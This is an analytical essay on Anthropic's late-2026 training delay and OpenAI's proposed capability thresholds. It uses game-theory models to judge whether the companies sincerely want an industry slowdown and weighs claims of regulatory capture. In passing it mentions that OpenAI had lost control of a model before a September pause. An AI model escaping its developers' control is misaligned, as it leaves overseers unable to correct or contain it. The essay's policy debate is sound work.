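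The next announcements came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Its flotation had raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A few weeks before the announcements, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the speedup.

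Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the main delay and the transfer of staff. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the pause in releases, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds details from Amodei's notes.

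| What Anthropic announced | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, will start in January instead of November | Smaller research projects continue and make up some of the lost time |
| No general release of new frontier models for now | Current models stay on sale |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on the abilities of later models | Safety work is exempt, and the rule is experimental |
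| More than 100 technical staff move from building capabilities to projects such as alignment | The transfers were still going on at the start of December |

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and let regulators block models that lacked adequate safeguards.

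A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that these limits can change over time, and that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. Progress would be measured mainly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman don't say what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that different companies calculate perplexity differently.

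Both companies say they want a slower pace, but neither has said it wants to stop. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman and Brockman think it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Critics who treat every new model as proof of hypocrisy are therefore holding the companies to a goal that neither has stated. The fair standard is the slower pace they say they want.

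### Why both companies might race anyway

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first company, then the second.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second company slows, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, though both would rather have slowed together and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI is describing the company that slows alone and gets 0 when it writes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, that without shared standards the more cautious companies would be at a disadvantage.

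Suppose a different company is enthusiastic about racing. It values mutual racing at 3 and mutual slowing at 1, and its other two payoffs stay the same. By racing, it gets 4 instead of 1 if the other company slows, and 3 instead of 0 if the other company races, so it races too. An observer who sees a company race can't tell whether it is reluctant or enthusiastic.

A Boltzmann observer may think he can tell from a company's decisions to race whether it is reluctant or enthusiastic. With β at 1 and a rival that always races, he expects a reluctant company to race 73% of the time and an enthusiastic one 95% of the time. Each decision to race multiplies the odds of enthusiasm by only 1.3, but if he starts at 50%, ten such decisions make him 93% sure. A reluctant company may in fact race every time, because it takes these decisions carefully and racing is always its best reply. The observer then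 wrongly concludes that it is enthusiastic, because he expected a reluctant company to slow down by accident in about one decision in four.

Companies meet more than once, which can make slowing possible without a law. Suppose each company gives the next round δ times as much weight as the present one, and each slows until the other races, after which it races for ever. Slowing is worthwhile if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

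This requires only moderate patience, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company that expected the winner of the current round to win everything would also put little weight on later rounds.

A law could change the payoffs. If a regulator catches a racing company with probability d and fines it F, racing is worth dF less on average. Racing gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so slowing becomes the better choice once dF is more than 1. A fine of 5 would be enough if the regulator caught more than one offender in five. Embedded evaluators raise d, while secret violations lower it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists secret violations among Amodei's worries about agreements with authoritarian governments.

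The real race involves more than two companies. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed together while Google raced, each might end up closer to 0 than to 3. A private agreement to slow down could also count as illegal collusion between competitors, and Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The lack of such an agreement is therefore poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

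### What would tell a reluctant company from an enthusiastic one

An observer learns more when a company slows down alone. With the same payoffs, slowing down while a rival races lowers a reluctant company's payoff by 1 and an enthusiastic company's by 3. At β = 1, the reluctant company would slow down 27% of the time and the enthusiastic one 5%, so seeing it happen once raises the observer's probability that the company is reluctant from 50% to 85%.

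The company has to give up something substantial by taking the step, though, and it is hard to say how much Anthropic lost by its delay. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in such a close race, but the smaller research projects recover some of that time. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but UA.News reports that a broker recommended the shares and an important index added them on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that Anthropic lost nothing by the delay. OpenAI's pause in September is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had just lost control of a model and might have stopped to protect itself.

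Support for a binding rule is better evidence in principle. A rule that binds everyone replaces mutual racing with mutual slowing, which is worth 3 instead of 1 to the reluctant company and 1 instead of 3 to the enthusiastic one. If the company's support would decide the matter, the reluctant one gives it 88% of the time and the enthusiastic one 12% of the time. If the rule has no chance of passing, a company can support it without any risk of being bound by it, so its support is weak evidence. An observer should therefore look most closely at the details that determine d and F, such as who inspects and what the penalties are. An enthusiastic company that wanted to look responsible would support a rule with a vague threshold and weak enforcement.

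By this standard, Amodei has offered more than Altman and Brockman, because he asks for outside auditors and a regulator that can block a model. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. But he doesn't say how capable a model must be before the rules apply. OpenAI says even less about enforcement, though it has agreed to publish its commercially sensitive perplexity scores. In his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the writer Stephen Downes says he thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to no limits.

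In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to Amodei's aims, raises a more basic question, which is whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first is about what rivals would do. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause, and thinks he should say so. The answer would show how much of Amodei's position depends on his rivals. It wouldn't show that he is insincere about slowing down, since a person can prefer slow development to both fast development and a complete halt.

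Mowshowitz also doubts whether the commitments are enforceable. He reports that companies are letting evaluators see less than an employee could, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that wanted a slowdown might also limit access, but this makes its other promises harder to check.

### Wanting a slowdown for the wrong reasons

A company can also prefer mutual slowing for reasons unrelated to safety. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the leading companies because each better model costs so much more than the last. A company that only wanted to save money would rank mutual slowing above mutual racing, as a company worried about safety does, and would behave the same way in the game.

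Other critics suspect that the companies want to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of *regulatory capture*, or shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei has a plan to align AI but not the officials in charge of it. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October 2026. UA.News reports that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws.

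The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that industries usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in public and are mostly wary of the industry. He also thinks businesses lose influence as an issue becomes more important to voters. The critics have their own interests too. Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, heads the chip maker Nvidia, which sells the equipment for new models. None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but an observer who discounts Amodei's words because he profits from them should discount Huang's for the same reason.

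The table gives rough predictions for three motives. They follow from the arguments above, and nobody has measured them.

| What the company does | Wants everyone to slow down for safety | Wants everyone to race | Wants less competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Calls publicly for a slowdown | Likely | Possible, for its reputation | Likely |
| Slows down alone at a high cost | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
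| Supports strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Supports strict rules that burden itself more than newcomers | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. If the threshold is high, small companies would be exempt, and Anthropic's support for the rules would count in its favour. If a regulator sets the threshold low enough to include start-ups, the proposal would fit Le Pogam's suspicion much better.

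Anthropic's conduct in January should provide further evidence. If it extends the delay while Google and others release new models, the cost will be much harder to dispute. Starting training on time would be weaker evidence, because Amodei always said he would go ahead once he was satisfied with the safeguards. Outsiders will also know whether he had good reason to be satisfied only if the evaluators can see enough to tell them.
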